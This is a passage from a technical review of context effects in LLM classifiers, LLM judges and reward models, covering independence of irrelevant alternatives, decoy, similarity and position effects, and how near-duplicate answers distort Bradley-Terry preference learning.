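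They used banking queries, other user requests and news stories, each with a known correct label. For each text, they first found the strongest rival, the wrong label that Jev gave the highest probability. If a customer writes that a new card hasn't come, for example, the correct label might be "card arrival" and the rival "card delivery estimate". Jev first chose between these two labels, then from a list that added a third, with the labels in every order. The analysis of shifts covers the 647 of 2,500 texts for which Jev had given both the correct label and the rival a probability of at least 5%.

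The outcome is the log-odds of the correct label against the rival:

L = ln( P(correct) / P(rival) )

Under independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), adding a third label doesn't change L, the log odds between the first two. L is measured in nats because it uses natural logarithms. A rise of 0.69 nats doubles the odds, and a shift of 0.3 nats moves a probability of 0.70 up to about 0.76 or down to about 0.63.

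Jev usually returns slightly different probabilities when it receives the same call twice, so L would move a little even if the third label had no effect. The researchers therefore ran every list twice and calculated, for each text,

y = s² − (n₂² + n₃²) / 2

Here s is the measured shift, n₂ is the difference between the two runs of the two-label list, and n₃ is the same difference for the three-label list. The second term subtracts the amount that noise adds to s² on average. If s is 0.30, n₂ is 0.10 and n₃ is 0.20, then y is 0.065, which corresponds to a true shift of about 0.25. Noise can make y negative for a single text, so the researchers averaged y over many texts before taking the square root.

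| Added label | Typical shift, banking queries | Typical shift, other requests | Average shift, added label last | Average shift, added label first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated topic | 0.20 | 0.23 | +0.05 | −0.01 |
| Random label from the same set | 0.20 | 0.21 | +0.03 | +0.05 |
| Similar to the correct label | 0.31 | 0.26 | +0.01 | +0.10 |
| Similar to the rival | 0.32 | 0.24 | +0.10 | +0.18 |
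| Paraphrase of the rival | 0.52 | 0.43 | +0.36 | +0.57 |

The typical shift counts movement in either direction. In the average shift, opposite movements cancel, and a positive value means a net shift toward the correct label. All the typical shifts are larger than noise alone would produce. Even adding an unrelated news topic, to which Jev gave at most 0.1% of the probability, typically moved the odds by at least 0.20 nats, though in no consistent direction.

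These shifts seldom changed the winning label. Adding the paraphrase changed Jev's top choice for 15% of all banking queries, adding any other label changed it for 5% or 6%, and repeating an identical call changed it for 1%. The shifts matter more to a company that uses the probabilities themselves. If it sends every message below 0.70 to a human, for example, that threshold may work for one list of labels but be wrong for another.

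The study also tested whether the shifts fit an attraction effect or a similarity effect. Adding a label that resembles the rival should lower the correct label's odds under attraction and raise them under similarity. The odds rose by 0.10 nats (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.12), so the researchers rejected attraction.

The evidence for similarity is weaker than it sounds. A random label also raised the odds slightly, which leaves about 0.07 nats for resemblance to explain. Adding a label that resembled the correct one should have hurt the correct label, but it had no detectable effect when listed last and helped the correct label when listed first. The researchers also rejected only a loose version of the attraction effect, because they chose the added labels for similarity in meaning and did not establish that the rival dominated them. They leave a proper attraction test, a compromise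 test and a test of regularity to future work.

Generative models can be similarly unstable when they answer surveys. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes a model that, when asked about family, might give "very important" 84% and "not very important" 7%, but 75% and 15% when "not at all important" is removed. Removing the bottom of a scale could reasonably change what the next step up means, but the model had given the removed option very little probability, so there was little to redistribute among the others. The example has no noise estimate, so it is weaker evidence than the Jev results.

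### Paraphrases and long lists

The paraphrase in the Jev study corresponds to X′, the reworded copy of answer X. If the paraphrase is as strong as the original rival, IIA predicts that the correct label's probability will fall from 0.66 to about 0.49, because it now competes with two rivals of that strength. Elimination by aspects predicts that the two wordings will split the original rival's share and leave the correct label at 0.66.

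Jev came much closer to the second prediction. The correct label's share fell only from 0.656 to 0.640. But the paraphrase received about a third of the two wordings' combined share, not the half an even split would have given it. It scored higher than the original wording in a quarter of cases.

The largest violation of IIA in the experiment is therefore also the easiest to defend. Adding a second name for delivery estimates doesn't make a message less likely to be about a card's arrival. A classifier that obeyed IIA would still lower the probability of card arrival, and if a wrong label had enough paraphrases, their combined probability would exceed the right label's.

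The effect of unrelated labels is harder to defend. The researchers started from a baseline of two labels and extended the list step by step to 255. When the extra labels came from other domains, the typical shift in the odds grew from 0.26 nats at 4 labels to 0.68 at 32 and 1.02 at 255. A shift of 1 nat turns a probability of 0.70 into either 0.46 or 0.86, depending on its direction. The average shift also came to lower the correct label's odds, and accuracy fell from 85.3% to 81.4%. Extra labels from the same domain did less harm, shifting the odds by 0.80 nats at 255 labels and lowering accuracy by 1.5 percentage points.

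The growth depends on the options, not on the amount of text in the call. Adding up to 128 unrelated yes/no questions to the same call moved the probabilities for the original question by less than 0.001 on average. Jev apparently reads the options of one question together but processes each question separately.

### What separate scoring gains and loses

If the list causes the shifts, one remedy is to leave it out. The Jev researchers asked a separate yes/no question about each label and picked the label with the highest probability of "yes". This nearly eliminated the dependence on the list, with typical shifts of at most 0.02 nats. But the method picked the correct label 8.7 percentage points less often than Jev did with the list. With 128 labels the gap was larger, with 69.3% correct without the list and 84.9% with it.

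Ties explain little of this loss. Labels tied for first place in only 3.9% of calls, and counting every such tie as a success would still leave accuracy at 78.5%, against 85.4% with the list. More likely, the list helps the model see which distinction matters. When a customer asks where a card is, a model asked only "Is this message about a card delivery estimate?" can easily answer yes. If "card arrival" is also on the list, the model can tell that "card delivery estimate" has a narrower meaning.

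Kev-4B scores each label separately, so its odds barely move when the list changes. On the texts where the correct label and the rival were both plausible, it was slightly more accurate than Jev with two labels, at 74.7% against 72.9%. With 255 labels, most of them unrelated, Kev-4B fell to 57.8% and Jev to 62.7%. A small base language model that read the whole list was the most sensitive of the three, with shifts of 0.70 to 1.10 nats, but also the least accurate, at 54.9% with two labels, so reading the list evidently doesn't help every model.

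By contrast, *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) offers evidence for scoring answers separately. It compared pairwise judging with scoring single answers from 1 to 7. After a judge preferred one of two answers, another model rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, with instructions not to change its content. Averaged over four open models from the Llama and Qwen families, the rewrite reversed about 35% of pairwise preferences but only 9% of those based on separate scores.

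These reversals aren't context effects, because the answer itself changed and the choice set still contained two options. But they show how much the judging format can change a verdict. If a researcher scored X and Y separately, then asked for a choice among X, Y and D, any shift could come from the new format or the added option.

Separate scores are stable partly because they are coarse. When two answers followed instructions equally well, their separate scores were identical in 85% to 93% of cases, while pairwise judges declared a tie in only 2% to 7%. The identical scores were correct, but a scale that produces many ties is less useful for choosing among good answers. But coarseness explains only part of the stability. When one answer broke the formatting instructions and sounded more assertive, separate scores still ranked the compliant answer first about as reliably as before, while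 pairwise accuracy dropped sharply.

The two findings are compatible if the benefit of comparison depends on the task. A model can check whether an answer has exactly three paragraphs without seeing another answer, but it needs to see both banking categories to tell where one ends and the next begins. Judging which explanation of vaccines is better probably involves both kinds of question.

### Changing the third answer

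Tripathi and colleagues also ran a small test with real rival answers. Two Llama 3 models ranked three answers to the same prompt, then ranked them again with one answer replaced by a new one. The other two appeared in the same order both times. Replacing the answer shown last reversed the ranking of the other two in 10.5% of cases for the 8-billion-parameter model and 7.1% for the 70-billion-parameter model. Replacing the answer shown first reversed it in 17.0% and 13.5% of cases, respectively.

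The third answer may not account for all of these reversals, which affected one verdict in ten, because the researchers did not report how often the same judge would reverse itself if it saw the same three answers again. They also did not control what the third answer was like, so the reversals can't be sorted into attraction, similarity or other effects. The effect was larger when the changing answer came first, which matches Jev, whose odds also moved more when a similar label came first in the list. Perhaps the first option a model reads influences how it interprets the ones that follow.

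Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024), in *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking*, removed an option instead of adding one. They had five models, including GPT-4o, rank the four possible answers to each of 1,140 multiple-choice exam questions, then deleted one answer and had the models rank the remaining three. On a scale where 100 means the order of those three stayed the same, scores were 65 to 81 when the deleted answer was wrong and 50 to 66 when it was correct.

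Zhao and colleagues concluded that irrelevant alternatives easily sway the models, but their scores are hard to interpret. The scores depend on the number of edits needed to turn one order into the other, and if an edit means inserting or deleting an item, two random orders of three answers would average 67. Llama-3-70B scored about that when a wrong answer was removed and 50 when the correct one was removed. A score well below chance suggests that something besides a change of preference affected the measure, such as the new positions of the remaining answers. Position certainly affected the models' choices in this study, where swapping two answers reversed about a third of GPT-4o's pairwise choices.

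The lower scores after the correct answer is removed also have an ordinary explanation. A model that knows the correct answer will put it first both times, which keeps much of the ranking the same. Without it, the model has to rank three wrong answers, and there may be no good reason to put one above another. The researchers acknowledge that exam questions with a right answer are an imperfect test of preference.

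### Near-copies among rival answers

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) is the closest existing study to a direct test. Eight language models answered 200 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Four LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 5.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-4.1 nano) then picked the best of two or three anonymous answers, making 138,400 judgments in total.

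The test relies on models from the same family writing alike. One set of three answers came from two related models, such as two versions of Mistral Small, and an outsider. The comparison set replaced the second related model with an unrelated one of similar strength. IIA predicts the same odds between the outsider and the first model in both sets. If a near-copy mainly takes votes from the answer it resembles, the outsider should do better against the first model when the near-copy is present.

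The outsider's log-odds rose by 0.10 nats on average (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.16), which raised its odds by about a tenth. The shift was positive for all four judges and about the same size when the researchers chose the unrelated model at random. This is a similarity effect, in the same direction as the one found with Jev.

However, much of it may not depend on how the judge reads the set. These figures pool 200 prompts, and related models tend to do well and badly on the same ones. Suppose two versions of a model both write excellent code and poor poems. Adding the second version will take votes from the first on coding prompts, where the first was winning, and few votes from any model on poems. The pooled odds then shift towards the outsider even if the judge satisfies IIA on every prompt. A population with fixed rankings can produce a similarity effect in the same way.

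To remove this influence, Bakshi and colleagues compared the odds within each prompt. The average shift fell to 0.03 nats, with an interval that includes zero. A shift was still clear for GPT-4.1 nano and DeepSeek V3.2, at 0.12 nats each, but not for the other two judges.

The one exception was Claude Haiku 5.5 when the related models were a smaller and a larger one from the same generation. There, the larger model gained votes and the outsider lost them. An attraction effect could explain this, because the smaller model's answer will often be a weaker version of the larger one's. But the study did not establish which answers dominated which, and it did not test for attraction or compromise effects.

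### Decoys among medical web pages

Liu and He (2024) tested for a decoy effect in judgments of medical misinformation in *The Decoy Dilemma in Online Medical Information Evaluation*. They asked nine models to rate the credibility of web pages about three COVID-19 treatments on a five-point scale. Each prompt contained a page with correct information, a target page with misinformation, and a third page. The third page was either a decoy, written to be more obviously false than the target, or, in the control condition, a random article. Each model rated each set of pages 45 times.

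In the main version, the model worked through four searches in one conversation and could see its earlier ratings. The published averages for two of the Claude 3 models duplicate those of a Llama model, so the counts here exclude them. Across the other seven models and three topics, the decoy significantly raised the target's rating in 12 of 21 comparisons and lowered it in 3. GPT-4o rated the target higher on all three topics, by 0.3 to 0.5 points. Liu and He concluded that larger and newer models were more vulnerable, and that models were more vulnerable than people. Their 540 human participants showed no significant effect on any topic overall, though some subgroups did.

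When the same seven models handled each search separately, the effect largely disappeared, and the target's rating rose significantly in 5 comparisons and fell in 6. The three pages in each set were the same, so something about the longer conversation must have produced the difference. A model that has just given low ratings to a series of decoys might rate the next target higher to keep its rating distinct from theirs. It would then be responding more to its own previous ratings than to the current choice set.

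The design also leaves some doubt about what the decoy did. The control set had a random article as its third page instead of no third page, so a credible article there might have lowered the target's rating without the decoy having raised it. On hydroxychloroquine, GPT-4o gave the decoy a higher average rating than the target, 3.57 against 3.27, so it did not judge the decoy to be inferior. The statistical test also covers only the target's rating. If the correct page's rating rose equally, the gap between true and false information would be unchanged, and there would be no context effect on the preference between the two. Higher ratings for misinformation would still be a problem for a service that hides pages below a fixed score.

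### The pull of the middle

Position bias can look like a context effect even when the model ignores the content of the added option. In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) had three models choose among résumés and among paint colours for a child's room. Each set contained options of similar quality, shown in every possible order. When the options were high-quality, the models tended to pick the first one. When they were weaker, the models favoured later positions, and GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku sometimes favoured the second of three. With its randomness set to zero, GPT-4o-mini always picked the colour in the middle position in one of the four quality groups. Llama 3 8B did not favour the middle position, and in one group it never picked the colour there.

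A preference for the second position looks the same as a compromise effect if the experimenter lists the options in their natural order. Suppose the vaccine answers are sorted by length, with Y first, X second and the far longer Z third. X is then in the middle both on the page and in its attributes. If adding Z raises X's share, the model may be choosing the middle answer or just the second one. The recruiter study, which found a compromise effect, avoided this problem by using all six orders.

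Balancing the order of answers does not remove every effect of position. Suppose a judge picks a position without regard to content on 30% of calls. On the rest, it prefers X to Y 80% of the time and never prefers a third answer, D. With two answers in balanced order, X gets 71% and Y gets 29%, a ratio of 2.4. With three, X gets 66%, Y gets 24% and D gets 10%, a ratio of X to Y of 2.8. This change in the ratio violates IIA, although D had no influence on the judge's preference. Bakshi and colleagues used an unrelated answer of matched strength in their comparison sets partly for this reason.

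Regularity is a safer test here. X's share fell from 71% to 66% because positional picks were spread over three answers instead of two. With balanced orders, positional picking can lower X's share when D is added, but it can't raise it if X started above a third, so a rise would need another explanation.

Position effects can also hide a real preference, so it is risky to dismiss them as harmless tie-breaking. Yin and colleagues found that with randomness set to zero, order alone decided the choice between colours in every pair they tested. When they allowed more randomness and sampled repeatedly, 8 of the 12 pairs showed a real preference for one colour, which position had been overriding. An experiment that runs each prompt once with randomness at zero, as the exam-ranking study did, can therefore miss such a preference.

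*Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) reports that models pick options nearer the top of the list as the number of options grows. Numbering the options in reverse made no difference, so the models were responding to position, not to low numbers. A judge that ranks twenty answers in one prompt may barely consider the last few.

Position bias is much weaker in recent judges, at least when they compare two answers. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, swapped the order of two answers and counted how many verdicts changed, then subtracted the changes that occurred when they repeated the same prompt. The five LLM judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, changed at most 6 verdicts in 100. Two judges from 2024 changed 21 and 37. Jev changed 8, and other decision models changed as many as 24. Nobody appears to have checked whether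 the pull towards the middle of three options has weakened too.

### The experiment still to run

A direct test would start with two fixed answers to the same question, X and Y, and one judge prompt that asks for a single winner. The judge would see the pair in both orders, then the same pair with a third answer in all six orders. Five versions of the third answer would cover the main possibilities:

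- one that is worse than X on accuracy and brevity but more accurate than Y
- its mirror image, dominated by Y but not by X
- one that is worse than both
- a near-copy of X
- an extreme answer that puts X in the middle.

An answer written to be inferior may not look inferior to the judge, so independent graders would have to confirm which answers dominate which, and the judge's own pairwise verdicts would provide a second check. Rath and colleagues' work on human perception suggests that a decoy helps its target only if the competitor doesn't clearly beat the decoy, so the test should also record how often Y beats the decoy.

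Some pairs should be close to evenly matched, so that X's share has room to rise. In others, Y should be better by a known margin, for example because X contains a planted factual error. Those pairs would show whether a decoy can make the judge pick the worse answer. The recruiter study could not show this because its candidates were evenly matched.

The main comparison would be between X's share of all verdicts with and without the third answer. This tests regularity, the condition that adding an option never raises an existing option's share. If X starts with about half the votes and the orders are balanced, careless choices based on position can't raise its share. Variation between prompts can't raise it either, because it works like variation between people with fixed rankings. Ten calls for each order would give an estimate of noise and allow the same comparison within each prompt.

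With 200 questions, this comes to 64,000 calls per judge. At the prices Lukassen and colleagues report for pairwise judgments, the calls would cost about $170 with GPT-6.1 Sol, $470 with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and $3 with Jev. Prompts with three answers are longer, so the cost would be somewhat higher, but still small compared with what developers spend on evaluation.

No published study appears to have run this experiment. Bakshi and colleagues came closest. They used fixed answers, a controlled third answer and repeated judgments, but they used only three of the six orders and tested only for similarity. Their data could still give a first look at regularity, because the same judges also compared every pair of answers on its own. The researchers plan to release the answers and judgments. Someone could then find the sets in which a smaller model's answer is clearly a worse version of the answer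 from a larger model in the same family, and check whether adding it made the judges choose the larger model's answer more often.

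## What reward models can and cannot learn about the choice set

Most trained reward models score each answer separately, so adding a third answer can't change the scores of the other two. But the people who labelled the training data may have seen several answers together, and any effect a third answer had on their choices can carry over into the scores.

### One score per answer

Most reward models rest on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model gives each answer a score, r, and predicts how often one answer will beat another:

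P(X beats Y) = exp(r(X)) / [exp(r(X)) + exp(r(Y))]

If X scores 1 and Y scores 0, X should win 73% of their comparisons. Scores of 6 and 5 give the same prediction, because only the difference matters. Training fits these predictions to the recorded choices.

The version for larger menus, usually called the logit model, divides by a longer sum:

P(X; A) = exp(r(X)) / [sum of exp(r(y)) over every answer y in A]

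Dividing X's probability by Y's cancels the sum and leaves exp(r(X) − r(Y)), which is the same whatever else A contains. The formula therefore guarantees independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Pfannschmidt, Gupta and Hüllermeier point out in *Learning Choice Functions* (2019) that any method that scores each option separately chooses independently of context. If a developer generates sixteen answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, a seventeenth answer can replace the winner but can't change the order of the original sixteen.

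A reward model can still learn a context effect from its labels. In the vaccine example, the judge split evenly between X and Y, but chose X 60 times in 100 when D was added. A reward model fitted to the three-answer choices will score X above Y by ln(0.60/0.40), or 0.41, whereas labels from the pair alone would have made the two scores equal. The 0.41 gap remains when D is absent, and a neural network will probably extend some of it to other long, accurate answers. Testing the reward model for context effects would not reveal the problem, because its score for each answer doesn't depend on the alternatives.

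### Three good answers against one

Developers usually ask annotators to compare two answers, which keeps a third answer from influencing the label, but some menus are larger. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) mention tools that suggest several replies to a customer service agent and then learn from the one the agent sends. They argue that choices from such menus are bound to violate IIA, because almost any text has paraphrases.

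In their example, a chatbot guesses people's favourite pet, and people split evenly between "dog" and "cat". Adding "feline" as a third option should leave "dog" at one half and give "cat" and "feline" a quarter each. A logit model that gives all three words the same score instead predicts one third each, which would require some dog lovers to switch to cats just because there is a second word for them.

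The same mismatch is more harmful when a developer infers scores from choices. If people choose "dog" twice as often as "cat" from the three-word menu, the best-fitting score for "dog" is ln 2, or about 0.69, higher than the score for "cat", even though the population has no preference between the animals.

The researchers based an experiment on the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 tended to answer in one short sentence, while GPT-4 added some information about him. Suppose 70% of people prefer the informative kind of answer and 30% prefer the concise kind. With one answer of each kind, the GPT-4 answer's fitted score is higher by ln(0.70/0.30), or 0.85. Now suppose there are three GPT-4 answers and one from GPT-3.5, and the people who want information have no preference among the three. Each GPT-4 answer gets a third of 70%, or 23.3%, of the choices, while the GPT-3.5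 answer still gets 30%. The GPT-3.5 answer's fitted score is now higher than each GPT-4 answer's by ln(0.30/0.233), or 0.25.

To see how much support the GPT-4 kind would need, let p be the share of people who prefer it. Each GPT-4 answer gets p/3 and the GPT-3.5 answer gets 1 − p. The GPT-4 kind scores higher only if

p/3 > 1 − p, which means p > 0.75.

A kind of answer that fills three of the four places on the menu would therefore lose even if 74% of people preferred it. In general, if the answers of each kind are interchangeable, a kind needs a larger share of the choices than its share of the menu to win. It needs more than 75% if it has three places out of four, and more than 50% if it has one out of two.

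In the experiment, GPT-4 simulated the annotators. Before choosing an answer, it read an instruction that asked for a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time. It chose an answer written by GPT-4 about 70% of the time, whether the menu held two answers or four. Xu and colleagues then trained reward models, based on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, on 800 menus of each size and tested them on 1,000 new pairs. The model trained on pairs predicted the choice correctly about 70% of the time, roughly the most that a fixed preference for one kind of answer could achieve. The model trained on menus of four was correct less than 50% of the time and tended to give the GPT-3.5 answer the higher score.

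The researchers report results for a single question, which they picked arbitrarily, and say other prompts gave similar results. Answers of the same kind to such a simple question are nearly interchangeable. Longer answers to a harder question would differ more in quality, so the votes might gather on the best one instead of splitting evenly. The experiment does clearly show that a reward model can go wrong even when annotators behave sensibly. The simulated annotators chose like a population with fixed rankings, and their choices are compatible with regularity, but the model assumed IIA, which those choices did not satisfy.

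Xu and colleagues also worked out what happens when a language model writes the menus at random. Let q be the probability that it produces the popular kind of answer, and n the number of answers on each menu. With unlimited data, training ends up favouring the unpopular kind if the popular kind's support is below

F = (q − qⁿ) / (1 − qⁿ − (1 − q)ⁿ)

The threshold is the popular kind's average share of places on menus that contain both kinds. If q is 0.8, the threshold is 50% for menus of two and 66% for menus of four, and approaches 80% as menus grow. A language model that is already good at producing what people want therefore makes the problem worse, because the rare unpopular answer gets all of its supporters' votes. The result also applies to direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used method that trains the language model on preference data without a separate reward model.

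Some methods fail even with pairs of answers. Inclusive learning is meant to make a language model's output reflect the range of preferences in the population, and it uses the log of each answer's probability as its score. If 60% of people prefer one idea to another, the method makes each wording of the preferred idea 1.5 times as probable as each wording of the other. But if the preferred idea has 10 wordings and the other has 100, the model will express the preferred idea only 13% of the time (15 out of 115). Long answers have far more possible wordings than short ones, so Xu and colleagues expect this method to favour long answers.

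### What pairs leave out

The simplest fix is to convert each choice from a large menu into several pairwise comparisons. Xu and colleagues suggest this as a heuristic that might be more robust, but whether it helps depends on what the annotator recorded. If the annotator only picked a winner, the natural conversion counts it as beating each of the other three answers. An annotator who wants a concise answer then supplies three wins for GPT-3.5 over GPT-4, while one who wants information supplies only one win for GPT-4 over GPT-3.5, plus two wins over other GPT-4 answers. Per menu, GPT-3.5 averages 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 wins over GPT-4, and GPT-4 averages 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 wins over GPT-3.5, so the fitted scores are as wrong as before.

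| What the annotator sees and records | GPT-4 wins over GPT-3.5, per menu | GPT-3.5 wins over GPT-4, per menu | Fitted advantage of GPT-4's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer of each kind, picks one | 0.7 | 0.3 | +0.85 |
| One GPT-3.5 and three GPT-4 answers, picks one | 0.7 | 0.9 | −0.25 |
| The same four answers, ranks all of them | 2.1 | 0.9 | +0.85 |

A full ranking solves this problem because people who want information also report preferring the other two GPT-4 answers to the GPT-3.5 one. But it takes annotators more time, and they still read all four answers together, so an attraction or compromise effect could still affect the ranking.

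A developer who collects only pairwise comparisons avoids the Oppenheimer error but loses the data needed to model near-copies correctly. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) study a model in which a person who likes one answer more than average also tends to like similar answers more. This model doesn't assume IIA and can learn that cat lovers will split between "cat" and "feline". They prove that no number of pairwise comparisons can reveal these correlations, but that choices of the best of three can. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes a related proof by Qin and colleagues that pairwise labels can't identify the types of annotator in a mixed population, and that learning the types requires rankings of three or more answers.

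The Bradley-Terry formula can also mispredict pairwise choices between near-copies. It gives each option one score, so the log-odds of A over C must equal the log-odds of A over B plus those of B over C. Bakshi and colleagues tested this on 1.8 million human votes from Chatbot Arena. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, but their results against other models implied only 60.3%. Excluding ties, the log-odds between two versions of one model were 1.37 times as large as Bradley-Terry predicted (95% interval 1.20 to 1.76). At that ratio, a predicted win rate of 70% becomes 76%.

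The explanation, like the one for the attraction effect, is that similar options are easier to compare. Two versions of a model differ in only a few details, so the better one wins more consistently, while a choice between very different answers depends more on taste. The estimate for versions of the same model falls to 1.21 when the analysis counts ties, which are also more common between related models. A correction with four to six extra parameters roughly halved the error in the odds between related models and barely changed the leaderboard order.

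The idea that reward models have this problem is still a hypothesis, as Bakshi and colleagues acknowledge. Arena scores summarise a chatbot's performance over many prompts, while a reward model scores an answer to a particular prompt. But reward models' training data mix pairs of answers from the same language model with pairs from different ones, the kind of mixture that caused problems in the Arena.

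### Duplicates in the training data

A reward model's scores can also depend on which other answers are in the dataset, even if no annotator sees more than two at once. When annotators compare every pair of answers equally often, the standard method ranks answers by their average win rate against all the others. Voting theorists call this the Borda count, the points rule from the earlier example with five graders.

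Suppose annotators compare three descriptions of Paris that focus on romance, art and food. Romance beats art 60% of the time and beats food 60% of the time, while art beats food 75% of the time. Romance wins 60% of its comparisons on average and art wins 57.5%, so romance gets the highest score. Then someone adds a reworded copy of the food description. Romance still averages 60%, but art is now compared with two food descriptions and averages 63.3%, so art gets the highest score even though no annotator's preferences have changed.

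*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that the standard method is vulnerable to near-copies and shows a similar reversal in a small experiment. GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions of Paris and played three types of annotator who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. A reward model trained on the original data scored romance highest on average, while one trained with added near-copies scored art highest.

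The researchers' fix gives less weight to answers that resemble others. They represent each answer's content as a list of numbers, which places it at a point in space, and weight the answer by the share of the space closer to it than to any other answer. For example, if the space is a square with answers at three corners, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the last one at (0.9, 1) changes the first two weights to 0.34 and 0.24, and the similar pair gets the remaining 0.42 between them. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two answers' weights. With these weights, the scores for romance, art and food stayed about the same after the researchers added near-copies.

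The method requires the developer to choose a measure of distance and define the space of all possible answers. It also assumes that annotators value nearby answers almost equally, which may fail for two medical answers that differ only in the dose. The proof requires many comparisons of every pair of answers, but annotators often compare a newly generated pair only once. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar answers to address this. They make no claim about how often near-copies distort real reward models.

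The weights address only duplication. If a slightly worse copy of X made annotators more likely to choose X over Y, the labels would contain an attraction effect, and changing the weights would not remove it.

### Letting annotators reject every answer

An annotator who compares two bad answers still has to pick one, so the resulting scores can't distinguish a good answer from the less bad of two. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, give annotators the extra option of rejecting every answer and fix its score at zero. The probability of choosing X becomes

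P(X; A) = exp(r(X)) / [1 + sum of exp(r(y)) over every answer y in A]

A positive score now means that annotators would choose the answer over rejection more often than not, and a negative score means the opposite. Scores from the ordinary Bradley-Terry model lack this absolute meaning.

The change matters most when a developer generates many answers and keeps the best. Rho and Lee tested this on 1,000 film-review prompts, using a small language model to continue each review in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true quality of each continuation and simulated the annotators. When the system generated one answer per prompt, the reward model gave positive scores to 104 unacceptable answers. When it kept the best of 32, that number rose to 210, because a larger pool contains more bad answers that the reward model overrates. Generating two batches of 16 and requiring a higher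 score to accept an answer cut the number to 63. The average true quality fell slightly, from 0.486 to 0.466.

Rho and Lee note that their model still satisfies IIA, which they consider tolerable in this setting. But near-copies could make zero unreliable as the cutoff for an acceptable answer. Suppose 60% of annotators find an answer acceptable. It scores ln(0.60/0.40), or 0.41, when shown alone. If it is shown with a paraphrase, the two split those annotators, so each gets 30% of the choices and rejection gets 40%. Each version then scores ln(0.30/0.40), or −0.29, so the reward model classifies the answer as unacceptable even though most annotators would accept it. Their experiment couldn't reveal this problem because the simulated annotators followed the logit formula exactly.

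### Scores that depend on the set

Pfannschmidt and colleagues let an option's score change with the other options in the set. In one of their two designs, an option starts with a base score and gains an amount for each other option in the set. In their example, option a has a base score of 0.1 and gains 0.6 from b and 0.4 from c, for a total of 1.1. Option b starts at 0.2 and gains nothing from a and 0.6 from c, for a total of 0.8. Replacing c with d, which adds nothing to a and 0.7 to b, changes the totals to 0.7 for a and 0.9 for b, so b now ranks above a. The other design averages the rest of the set into a summary, then scores each option against that summary.

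Models like these fit whatever pattern the labels contain. They could learn that "feline" takes its votes from "cat", but they could also learn that a decoy's pronoun should affect who gets hired, as it did for GPT-3.5 in the recruiter study. They need labels from menus of three or more answers to learn either pattern, since pairwise labels contain no information about the effect of a third answer.

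Reinforcement learning needs a reward for each answer the language model writes, but a set-dependent reward model can't compute one until someone chooses the other answers in the set. A chatbot's user normally sees only one answer, so the developer would have to pick the others, and that choice could change what the chatbot learns.

No published study appears to have measured how a decoy affects a trained reward model that reads three or more answers together. The closest evidence comes from Bakshi and colleagues, who prompted language models to judge menus of three, but those models had no special training as reward models. The experiment proposed for LLM judges, with five versions of the third answer, would work on a set-dependent reward model with little change.

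### Majority cycles and pairwise preference models

A single score per answer can't represent every pattern of preferences, even when answers are compared only in pairs. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, assuming no ties, scores that put the majority's choice higher in every pair exist if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

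A group's preferences can form a cycle even when each person's are consistent. Suppose a third of people rank three answers X, Y, Z, another third rank them Y, Z, X, and the rest rank them Z, X, Y. Two thirds then prefer X to Y, two thirds prefer Y to Z, and two thirds prefer Z to X. Any set of scores must contradict at least one of those majorities.

Liu and colleagues also prove that cycles become almost certain as the number of answers grows, if at least three annotators draw their rankings at random from a certain kind of distribution. This is less worrying than it sounds, because the population's majority preferences contain no cycle in their model unless two answers have exactly the same appeal. Each answer's appeal is fixed, and the probability that a random annotator prefers one answer to another follows the Bradley-Terry formula. Cycles arise because a fixed panel of annotators is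 a small sample of the population, and with enough answers, some will be too close in appeal for the panel to order reliably. Adding annotators can address these cycles, but a population like the one with three equal groups would still have a cycle however many people took part.

The usual training method can miss the right scores even when majority preferences contain no cycles. In the Paris example, majorities prefer romance to art and art to food, so scores that match them exist, but the Bradley-Terry fit put art first once the data contained two food descriptions. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites work by Hollender and Kraiczy showing that when the majorities are consistent, reweighting the comparisons can make the fitted ranking agree with them.

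A developer can keep cyclic comparisons in the data by using a general preference model, which reads two answers together and estimates the probability that people prefer the first. The model can represent a cycle because it doesn't score each answer separately. But its input contains only two answers, so it can't represent how a third would change the preference between them.

A third answer can still affect a language model trained on pairwise preferences. Nash learning from human feedback, which Google DeepMind introduced, sets up a game between two language models, each trained to write the answer that people will prefer. If X and Y are the only possible answers and two thirds of people prefer X, the solution is always to give X. Suppose we add Z, and two thirds of people prefer Y to Z and two thirds prefer Z to X. The solution is now to give each answer a third of the time, as in rock,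 paper, scissors. Adding Z has raised Y's probability from zero to a third, which violates regularity. But the violation is a reasonable response to the added answer, because two thirds of people would prefer Z to a model that always answered X.

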